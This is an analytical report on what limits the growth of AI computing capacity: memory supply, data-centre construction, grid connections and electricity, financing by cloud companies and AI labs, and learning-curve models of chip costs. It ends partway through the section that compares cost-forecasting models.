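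Recent prices support TrendForce's view. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* gives its latest estimate, that contract prices for conventional DRAM will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, well below the increases of the spring and summer. TrendForce also expects flash storage to be oversupplied and its prices to fall in 2027. But slower growth in DRAM prices doesn't prove that supply has caught up, because it partly reflects price caps in long-term contracts, which cover nearly half of DRAM purchases.

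Sources also disagree sharply about how much DRAM is reaching buyers. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. In December, TrendForce estimated that total shipments were still growing. Both could be true if manufacturers are restricting sales to some customers while sending more memory to others, but a fall that large in total output would be hard to reconcile with TrendForce's data.

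TrendForce's forecast of lower prices depends as much on weak demand as on new fabs. UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* lists weak sales of consumer electronics, reduced orders from Chinese cloud companies, and possible limits on American data-centre construction. Lower phone production would help AI chip production, because memory makers could use the same wafers for HBM. But if prices fell because companies built fewer data centres, cheaper memory would indicate slower growth in computing capacity.

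Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. ITHome reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM could support 50% more chips. Peak computing capacity could therefore grow faster than memory production, but each chip would have room for fewer long-running agents. Memory would also cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because every stack still needs its own base die.

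## Limits set by construction and electricity

Finished chips add no computing capacity until a building with electricity is ready for them. A company can put up the building in about two years, but getting enough electricity to it often takes much longer.

### Building a gigawatt site

A developer first needs money, land, water and a source of electricity, and applies to the local grid operator for a connection. Local authorities have to approve the buildings, and large on-site generators usually need air-quality permits. Contractors then level the ground and put up the shell, a row of steel and concrete halls. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) bases its cost model on halls that each draw about 30 megawatts. At that size, a gigawatt site needs more than thirty halls.

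While the halls go up, other crews build a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of electricity from the transmission line. In the same design, electricity crosses the site at 34,500 volts and enters the halls at 480 volts. Outside air provides most of the cooling in cold regions, while hot and humid regions need chillers that use a lot of electricity. Engineers have to size the power supply for the hours of the year when demand is highest, which means about 131 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

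Chips go in last because they are expensive and lose value while idle. Technicians then test the equipment under load, and the grid operator checks that the site meets its technical rules. A failed test can delay the opening.

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical construction time at 18 to 36 months. Amazon's New Carlisle site fits that range. Amazon announced the project in April 2024, and 14 months later the site held 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 380 megawatts of IT power, assuming the same ratio of computing to power as the site had later. Roughly a year after that, the site had passed a gigawatt. Over that year, Amazon added around 55 megawatts a month, or nearly two 30-megawatt halls, while the finished halls were already running.

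Colossus 1 in Memphis went much faster. Its builder, xAI (now SpaceXAI), said it got the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days. But this covered only part of the usual work, because xAI fitted out an empty appliance factory instead of building a shell, and it ran mobile gas turbines until its substation was ready. The site was also only about an eighth the size of a gigawatt site.

Plans for sites close to completion have been fairly reliable. New Carlisle and Colossus 2, for example, reached the sizes that Epoch AI had projected in June 2026. This was an easy test because the forecasts looked only weeks ahead. The projections for Cedar Rapids and Hyperion, which run to late 2027 and early 2028, will be a harder test.

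Plans for sites where work has barely started are much less reliable. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that, based on satellite tracking, many on-site gas power projects for data centres are still at an early stage because of technical and financial difficulties.

### How much power data centres have

The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. It expects another 120 gigawatts by the end of the decade, with three quarters of the addition for AI. These totals include ordinary data centres, which run websites, company software and storage.

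Press reports give several figures for data centre electricity use in 2030, partly because they draw on different IEA publications. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives the latest figure, 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. It comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have adopted or announced. The often-quoted 946 terawatt-hours is the base case of the IEA's 2025 report. The tripling in the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* applies only to AI data centres, while use by all data centres roughly doubles.

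Data centres used about 490 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. This estimate combines the IEA's figure of 416 terawatt-hours for 2024, as given by Song and colleagues, with the 17% growth in 2025 that the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports. AI-focused data centres increased their use by 50% in 2025.

The capacity and electricity figures agree only if data centres draw less than half their capacity on average. Running 120 gigawatts around the clock would use 1,051 terawatt-hours a year, about twice the present total, and 240 gigawatts would use 2,102. AI data centres usually run at 60–80% of capacity. At 70%, the 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity would use about 550 terawatt-hours, more than the increase in the IEA's forecast. Some of the new capacity will open late in 2030 and use little electricity that year, but 1,000 terawatt-hours still looks low for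 240 gigawatts.

The IEA also follows 93 large sites built for AI. Their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and would reach about 50 gigawatts if companies finish them all. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* mistakenly applies the tenfold growth to all the world's data centres, but these sites make up only about 14% of the worldwide 120 gigawatts.

A tenfold rise in two years is 3.2-fold a year, whereas doubling the world total by the end of 2030 requires growth of less than 20% a year. The 93 sites started from almost nothing, so their growth rate is a poor guide to how quickly the world can add power.

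### Why power grows more slowly than computing

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so capacity can grow faster than the power that runs it. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 35%, the middle of the IEA's range for leading chips, then

growth in power = 2.5 / 1.35 = 1.85

or 85% a year. An efficiency gain of 30% gives 1.92-fold and one of 40% gives 1.79-fold. Over four years at the middle rate, computing would grow 39-fold and power 12-fold.

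Even at this slower growth rate, AI's power needs would soon exceed the IEA's forecast. The 33 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 need about 37 gigawatts of IT power, assuming 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which is between the ratios at New Carlisle and Colossus 2. The IEA forecasts 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity, which would bring the total to 127 gigawatts. At that rate, AI would need this much by the second half of 2028, more than two years before the IEA expects it. If the IEA's figure includes cooling and other overheads, the date would be the first half of 2028.

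The IEA's forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown. Power would grow about 1.3-fold a year, from 37 gigawatts to 127 by the end of 2030. With chips improving 35% a year, computing capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

This doesn't show that electricity will be the cause. In the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the outlook for 2030 stays close to the one from 2025 because of bottlenecks in both energy and technology supply. The *World Energy Outlook* names advanced packaging and memory alongside power equipment. Because the IEA's figures already reflect the chip shortage, a forecaster who combined them with a separate estimate of it would count it twice.

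### The wait for a connection

Song and colleagues estimate that the grid side of a project takes 5 to 10 years, compared with 18 to 36 months for the data centre. If a developer applied for a connection and started building on the same day, the finished data centre would wait 2 to 8.5 years for grid power. The wait varies greatly by region.

| Region | Operating capacity (MW) | Planned capacity (MW) | Time from planning to connection (years) |
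|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | 10 |
| Tokyo | 1,200 | 1,705 | 10 |
| Frankfurt | 800 | 1,228 | 7 |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | 7 |
| Virginia | 11,300 | 37,500 | 7 |
| Atlanta | 1,800 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Sydney | 750 | 1,102 | 3 |
| Dallas | 1,800 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 750 | 998 | 2 |

A developer who can't wait seven years for a grid connection in Virginia can consider Dallas instead, so a full grid in one region limits world capacity less than it limits capacity in that region. Moving helps only until the new region's grid is full too. The grid operators of Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands have temporarily stopped accepting new applications.

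Equipment shortages cause part of the wait. According to IEA figures that Song and colleagues cite, average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for the gas turbines used in power plants.

The queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. The traditional first-come, first-served rule gave developers a reason to apply early and in several places at once. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) cites about 100 gigawatts of planned data centres in Texas, more than the state's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts. In 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, expected only 33 gigawatts of new demand from data centres and cryptocurrency mining by 2031. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. The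 IEA accepts that in overloaded regions such as Texas and Northern Virginia, "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

Several grid operators now give priority to projects that are ready to build. Britain introduced this rule in 2025, and Germany and Texas followed in 2026. It should shorten the wait for serious developers, but it won't increase the supply of electrical transformers.

### The case that grids will stop the growth

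Some analysts expect electricity to limit AI's growth because data centres are adding demand far faster than power companies are adding supply. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, largely because of data centres. Its July 2026 auction, in which power companies commit to have generating capacity available in 2028–29, attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources, roughly a quarter of the increase.

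Crosier and colleagues explain why high electricity prices may not lead to enough new power plants. A plant takes years to build, its owner can't undo the investment, and demand may turn out lower than forecast. Each new plant also lowers the price of electricity, which reduces what its owner earns from existing plants. An owner with many plants can therefore earn more by building fewer new ones, even while demand rises.

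Their model of the Texas market begins with 8 gigawatts of demand from data centres, 55 gigawatts from other users, and a wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. In the most extreme case, nobody builds new supply for ten years. At constant prices, demand would grow each year by 6 gigawatts from data centres and by 3% from other users. The price roughly doubles over the decade.

In the model's tenth year, data centres use about 40 gigawatts, five times as much as at the start, while other customers' use falls from 55 gigawatts to 23. This happens because the model assumes that data centres will pay much higher prices than other customers will. On that assumption, a shortage of power plants would hurt households and factories long before it stopped AI.

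The model leaves out transmission limits and government intervention, either of which could stop data centres from outbidding other customers for electricity. Data centres can't use the electricity they bid for without a physical connection, and governments probably wouldn't let other customers lose more than half of their supply. The Netherlands already gives homes, hospitals, schools and national defence priority for new connections.

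### The case that companies will pay their way out

Others argue that electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI that companies will pay almost any price for it. The New Carlisle figures support the premise about cost. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $12.3 billion a year if it rented them all out at $2 an hour. If it has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and draws 70% of that on average, it uses 6.7 terawatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for American industry, that electricity costs about $540 million, or about 4% of revenue. Doubling the price would take only about another 4%.

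Newkirk and colleagues tested the second half of the argument. They compared a grid connection with three off-grid ways to power an AI training site, one using natural gas with diesel backup and two using solar panels and batteries. They required every option to be equally reliable at each location in the continental United States. Then they added together each option's electricity cost and the value of the computing lost while its power system was under construction.

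Solar power with batteries was rarely the cheapest option on electricity cost alone. When lost computing was also counted, one version was cheapest in 85% of locations. That version distributes direct current, which panels and batteries supply and chips use, so it needs no equipment to convert to alternating current and back. This saved 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, on average, which implies a remaining cost of around 40 cents. Under the assumption that gas equipment arrives faster, that version was cheapest in 55% of locations.

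Paying five times the normal price for electricity can make sense if it avoids a delay. At 41 cents per kilowatt-hour, the New Carlisle site would pay about $2.2 billion a year more than at 8 cents. A year's delay would cost it $12.3 billion in rent, enough to cover the extra electricity cost for five and a half years.

That comparison overstates the loss from delay, because a company that opens later can also buy its chips later. If it spreads the $35 billion cost of the site over five years, a year's delay puts off $7 billion of capital costs as well as the electricity bill. The net loss is then closer to $4.7 billion, or about two years of the extra cost of expensive power. Buying that power is therefore well worth it to avoid a five-year wait, but hardly so to save a few months.

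The result also depends on chips being available. If chips are scarcer than powered sites, a company whose site is late can install its chips elsewhere, so it loses much less computing.

Off-grid solar on this scale is also a large construction project. A site with a constant demand of 1 gigawatt needs at least 4 gigawatts of panels if they average 25% of their rated output, and these cover around 80 square kilometres. The site also needs 14 gigawatt-hours of storage for a 14-hour night, or 58 of the modelled 240-megawatt-hour battery systems, and more for cloudy weeks. Many of the locations where solar is cheapest won't have that much land for sale near a workforce and a fibre connection.

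The IEA doesn't seem to expect much of it by 2030. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate of 20–25 gigawatts of batteries at data centres by then. If they all stored four hours of output, they could power only six or seven gigawatts of data centres through such a night, and operators will want many of them for backup and to smooth swings in demand.

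Gas is the more popular choice so far. By August 2026, according to TRT Haber, the IEA had counted plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to data centres in the United States, 11 in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world. But the IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centres with only 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, which would still cover 17–30% of the new AI capacity in its forecast. Companies that haven't reserved a gas turbine can try generators based on jet engines, but Tom's Hardware reports shortages of those too, especially of turbine blades.

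Small nuclear reactors will probably come too late to matter this decade. Data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of this capacity, up from 25 at the end of 2024. But earlier research cited by Newkirk and colleagues found that the supply chains are unlikely to mature in time.

### Using the grid when it has room

Data centres could also connect sooner by using less electricity at the few times when the grid is short of it. Grid operators normally check whether a new customer could draw its full power at the hour of highest demand in the year. In most other hours, the grid has plenty of spare capacity.

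Song and colleagues cite an analysis by Duke University researchers, which found that the US power system could support 76 gigawatts of new demand, about 10% of the national peak, if the new customers accepted small cuts. The cuts would total 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year, equivalent to 22 hours at full power. For a site like New Carlisle, losing 0.25% of its rental income would cost about $31 million a year, far less than either waiting or leaving the grid.

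The 76 gigawatts is what power plants could supply across whole regions. An individual site also needs a power line and a substation with enough capacity, and it often has to wait for them. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide. Up to 1,600 gigawatts of these could connect in the near term with more flexible rules and technology that gets more out of existing lines. Both totals include wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres.

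Grid operators have started to change their rules for connecting customers. Song and colleagues compared nine operators. Six already offer connections that let the operator cut a customer's supply at times, and the other three are planning or discussing such connections. PJM wants to let large customers connect before it has finished upgrading the grid for them, and offers a faster route to those that bring their own power plants.

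Such schemes are hard to apply to sites that train models. Thousands of chips work in step, so the power draw of all the servers can jump at once, each by thousands of watts within milliseconds. Operators need batteries or other buffers to absorb these swings. Some grids also limit how fast a customer may change its demand. A one-gigawatt site would take 100 minutes to go from zero to full power under Alberta's limit of 10 megawatts a minute, and about 17 minutes under Denmark's limit of 60.

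### Local opposition

Residents and local governments can delay a project even if its developer has money and a grid connection. Song and colleagues report that developers have abandoned some projects after conflicts with local people. In 2026, Detroit's city council passed a resolution against unrestricted water use by data centres, and a nearby utility authority suspended one data centre's water supply for 12 months. A year's delay adds between a third and two thirds to a normal construction schedule. In Malaysia, residents of Johor, one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, protested in February over the industry's water use.

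Electricity bills cause much of the anger about data centres in the United States. After residential bills rose 20% in parts of New Jersey, both candidates for governor in 2025 made electricity costs central to their campaigns. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in its December 2025 auction to data centres that had not yet opened. The IEA, however, sees no clear relationship yet between growth in data-centre capacity and electricity prices.

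The effect of data centres on electricity prices depends on the place. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres raised American wholesale electricity prices by 2–6% on average between 2021 and 2025, and by more around the main clusters. A data centre can lower other customers' bills if it uses spare grid capacity and pays its share of the costs, but it can raise them if it needs new lines and the utility spreads the cost over everyone.

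The effect of opposition to data centers is hard to forecast. A rejected project may move to another county, in which case the world loses only a few months of one site's computing capacity. A moratorium across a grid region would reduce capacity more, especially in Virginia or Texas, where many of the planned sites are.

### When power could become the tighter limit

Planned chip production indicates how much power the industry will soon need. TSMC's planned packaging capacity would support 63–74 million new H100-equivalents in 2027. If new sites are 35% more efficient than Colossus 2, those chips will need 40–47 gigawatts of IT power. The IEA's forecast of 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity by the end of 2030 averages about 21 gigawatts a year. Unless construction is much faster than that average in 2027 and early 2028, companies could lack power for about half of the chips.

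TSMC forecasts an even tighter chip supply in 2027, after allowing for customers' access to power, which suggests that power is not the bottleneck. Rising rents for computing don't show which is scarce, since a shortage of either chips or power would cause them. A growing stock of uninstalled chips at cloud companies would be better evidence that power had become the bottleneck, although late cooling equipment or unfinished data halls could also cause chips to pile up.

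Companies that run short of power can also retire old chips early. Replacing H100s with GB200s gives 47% more 8-bit computing for the same chip power, and later generations should give more. World capacity would then keep growing without new grid connections, but each new chip would add less, because companies would have to switch off an older one to power it.

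## Limits set by money

Companies pay for a data centre long before it earns anything. A gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Until recently, the largest builders could cover such bills from operating cash flow, the money a company's existing business brings in after its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending on buildings and equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow, lease from someone else who borrows, collect advance payments from customers, or sell shares.

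### Spending overtakes cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to quarterly capital spending and operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

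The results for that quarter are now available, in billions of dollars. Oracle's quarter ran from June to August.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI expected the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.3 | 75.8 | −33.5 | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | early 2027 |
| Oracle | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | already past |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | third quarter of 2027 |
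| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 | third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | 198.5 | 230.0 | −31.5 | third quarter of 2026 |

Meta (2026) and Oracle (2026) gave their figures in earnings releases. Alphabet's come from International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) and Amazon's from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's cash flow comes from IT之家's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元、同比增 19%，归母净利润 366.29 亿美元、同比增长 32%* (2026). Microsoft reports capital spending of $45.2 billion, which is higher than in the table because it includes leased equipment.

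Together the five companies spent 16% more than their businesses brought in. Epoch AI's forecast was therefore right, or one quarter late if the crossing came in the second quarter, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports. The forecasts for single companies were less accurate. Alphabet crossed three quarters earlier than forecast, and Meta four quarters earlier. Alphabet's free cash flow would have been negative even without the $5.2 billion European fine it paid during the quarter.

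Spending also grew faster than the fitted trend. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion by their own measures, 83% more than a year earlier. Wall Street analysts had underestimated the increase. The Next Web (2026) reports that the analysts' average forecast of 2026 AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

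Most of these companies can easily cover a shortfall of this size. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, more than four times its shortfall. It held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

Oracle has less financial room. It sold $20 billion of shares in one quarter, and CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* reports that customers' advance payments covered $11.4 billion of its capital spending. S&P Global had downgraded its credit rating in July. Oracle now expects its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Most of its newest contracts require customers to pay in advance or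 bring their own chips, which shifts the financing to them.

AI labs mostly lease their hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks with more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The company uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if the payments stop. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

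The lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last. Other lenders provided $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

If Anthropic's lease repays the whole $34.5 billion in equal instalments at about 6% interest, it costs $8.2 billion a year. Leasing replaced a bill of almost four times Anthropic's yearly revenue with annual payments of a little less than one year's revenue.

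Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Anthropic deals are good evidence that lenders will finance a gigawatt or two, but weaker evidence about the next step, in which Broadcom and the lenders want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would take close to $700 billion, and on the same terms Broadcom would have to guarantee almost $600 billion of it.

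The Information argued the opposite, that capital has become the main bottleneck, when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out GPUs and have no large advertising or software business to pay for them. Both views can be right, since a small cloud company may be unable to borrow enough money while Google can't get enough chips.

### What the labs spend and earn

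Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that its computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the first nine months of 2025 to the same period in 2026, which implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Revenue rose roughly 12-fold, from about $2.7 billion to $33.2 billion. These costs therefore fell from about 160% of revenue to 57%.

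OpenAI hasn't reached that point. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its revenue in August at just over $40 billion a year, three times the level of a year before but still less than its computing budget. Comparisons between the two labs are imprecise because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

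Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 2.5-fold in the second quarter to 1.5-fold in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Even at the slower pace, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, enough to keep up with the company's computing costs. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. In that case, the company could struggle to pay for the computing it has already ordered.

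By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all on computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months and that Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic can therefore pay the first year's bills even if its revenue stops growing. Understanding AI estimates that it needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to pay the later ones.

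The labs' commitments are also the cloud companies' future sales. Anthropic has promised Google about $121 billion, equal to more than a fifth of Google Cloud's $561 billion order backlog. Amazon and SpaceX each expect over $100 billion from Anthropic. If one lab's revenue fell short of expectations, several of the largest builders would lose expected income at once.

### How far spending can grow

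According to the IEA, the world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025. If that grew 1.7-fold a year, the rate of the large cloud companies' capital spending, investment in 2030 would be

$565 billion × 1.7^5 = $8.0 trillion

World output is roughly $120 trillion. If it grows 5% a year in current prices, it will be about $146 trillion in 2030, and data centre spending would be 5.5% of it, up from about 0.5% in 2025. Investment of all kinds, from housing to factories, is about a quarter of world output. Data centres would account for more than a fifth of that investment in 2030 and almost all of it in 2033. Growth in data centre spending has to slow before 2033, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

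The five companies would run short of cash sooner. If their operating cash flow keeps growing 23% a year from its third-quarter level, it will reach about $1.8 trillion in 2030. At 70% annual growth, their capital spending would reach $7.7 trillion. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the other $5.9 trillion that year.

Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that the IEA expects another $4 trillion of investment by 2030, much less than the $18 trillion that growth of 1.7-fold a year would produce from 2026 to 2030. The IEA's total implies growth of only about 12% a year. If investment reaches $960 billion in 2026, as the trend suggests, an average of only $760 billion a year would remain for the next four years, so investment would have to fall after 2026.

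A fall in spending in 2027 looks unlikely. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors that they will spend considerably more than in 2026, and Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to raise its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion. The IEA's low total reflects shortages of chips and power equipment more than a shortage of money. The total also fits the IEA's power forecast, since 90 gigawatts of AI capacity at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost $3.4 trillion.

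If growth in capital spending slowed to 23% a year, the growth rate of cash flow, and a dollar kept buying 40–49% more computing each year, new capacity would grow 1.7- to 1.8-fold a year instead of about 2.5-fold. If spending stopped growing, new capacity would still grow 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year.

### Whether revenue will cover the cost

Sceptics compare the investment with AI revenue. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of annual revenue to justify its infrastructure, compared with the $50–100 billion it was earning.

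A rough calculation with newer figures gives a similar target. If investors want an 8% return and the equipment lasts five years, every $1 billion invested has to bring in $250 million a year. The investment of 2025 and 2026, about $1.5 trillion, would need around $380 billion a year in payments for computing. If AI companies spend 57% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did, they need annual revenue of about $670 billion. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. The calculation overstates the gap somewhat, because buildings last longer than five years and many of the chips earn money by running advertising and recommendation systems.

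Earlier infrastructure booms support the sceptics. British railway investment reached around 7% of national output in 1847 and fell by more than half within three years. Investment by American telecoms companies peaked at a little over 1% of output in 2000 and had roughly halved by 2003. Epoch AI estimates that spending on data centres, computing hardware and networks rose from 0.7% of American output to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Relative to the economy, AI investment is now above the telecoms peak but far below the railway peak. The two earlier booms ended at such different levels that the share of output alone can't predict when a boom will end.

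The case for the spending depends on how fast revenue is growing. You and Bye estimate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August. If the industry's revenue tripled every year while investment grew 1.7-fold, revenue would catch up with the target in about two years, but if revenue also grew only 1.7-fold, it would never catch up.

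Cloud companies' results support the same conclusion. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue doubled and its operating profit more than tripled, to $11.1 billion. These results partly overlap with the evidence from the labs, because the labs are among the largest cloud customers and pay some of their bills with investors' money.

Prices for old chips are more independent evidence of demand. On Oracle's September 2026 earnings call, chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that the company had found customers for every GPU whose contract expired in the quarter, at a price 20% higher than before. Most of these chips were at least four years old. That contradicts the sceptics' argument that chips lose their value before they pay for themselves, though only for a period when chips were scarce.

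The revenue figures justify most of what companies have already built, but not yet the commitments based on several more years of the same growth.

### If investors pull back

If returns disappoint, companies will cut new projects first. This would affect chip sales much more than capacity. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 30 million of them added that year, and a dollar buys 40% more computing in 2027.

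| Spending in 2027 | Capacity added (million) | Stock at year's end (million) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.7-fold | 71 | 121 | 2.4× |
| Stays the same | 42 | 92 | 1.8× |
| Falls by half | 21 | 71 | 1.4× |

Even if spending halved, the stock would grow by 40%. Additions would probably drop later than the table assumes, because companies have already signed contracts for much of 2027's equipment.

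Existing data centres would keep running even if their owners went bankrupt. Epoch AI puts the operating costs of a gigawatt site at $0.9 billion a year. A site like New Carlisle, with 700,000 H100-equivalents, could cover that by charging about 15 cents an hour for each, compared with the roughly $2 that OpenAI paid in 2025. Lenders who took over such a site would lose money on the loan but still earn more by renting out the chips than by switching them off.

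AI chips last only a few years, so a long slump in spending would eventually shrink the stock of working chips, as old ones failed faster than new ones replaced them. Railway lines and optical fibre, by contrast, stayed useful for decades after their investors lost money.

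## Predicting from elapsed time or from cumulative production

The estimates of capacity growth under slower spending assumed that a dollar would buy 40–49% more computing each year, however few chips companies bought. This is safe only if progress depends on elapsed time. If chips get cheaper because manufacturers gain experience from making them, a slump in sales would also slow the improvement in price-performance.

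### Two laws

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the name Moore's law for a more general rule, that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = C × e^(−rt)

Here t is the number of years, C is the starting cost and r is the rate of decline. AI chips gained 49% in computing per dollar each year, so the cost of a unit of computing fell by 33% a year (1 − 1/1.49), which makes r equal to ln 1.49, or 0.40.

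The older rule comes from Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, x, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = C × x^(−b)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20%, and ten doublings cut the cost by about 89%.

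Solar panels are the standard example of predicting price from cumulative production. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times. The article calculates a learning rate of 19% from these figures, meaning that the price fell 19% with each doubling, but its last step contains an error and the correct rate is 24%.

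### Why the two laws usually agree

In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that the two laws are indistinguishable when production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production is

x = X × e^(gt)

where X is its starting value and g its growth rate. Solving for time gives t = ln(x/X) / g. Putting this into Moore's law turns it into Wright's law, with

b = r / g

Any steady fall in cost will then look like a learning curve, whether or not anyone has learned anything from production.

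Real data follow Sahal's equation closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, separately estimated the rate of cost decline, the growth rate of cumulative production and the Wright's law exponent b for 51 technologies. Over 38 years, the cost of transistors fell at a rate of 0.498 a year, while their cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.582 a year. Sahal's equation divides the first rate by the second, which gives b = 0.856. Fitting Wright's law directly gives 0.849.

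Predictions from elapsed time and from cumulative production match this closely partly because a running total is smoother than the yearly figures it sums. One weak year may halve production, but it can't reduce the number of units already made. Cumulative production therefore often looks like a steady exponential even when yearly production doesn't, and it then adds little information beyond elapsed time.

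### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six models on 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to computer memory. They tested the models by hindcasting. For each year in a record, they fitted the models only to data from before that year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 37,745 forecast errors.

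| Model | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | The current year's production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative production and the current year's production | Worst at long horizons |
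| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast poorly |

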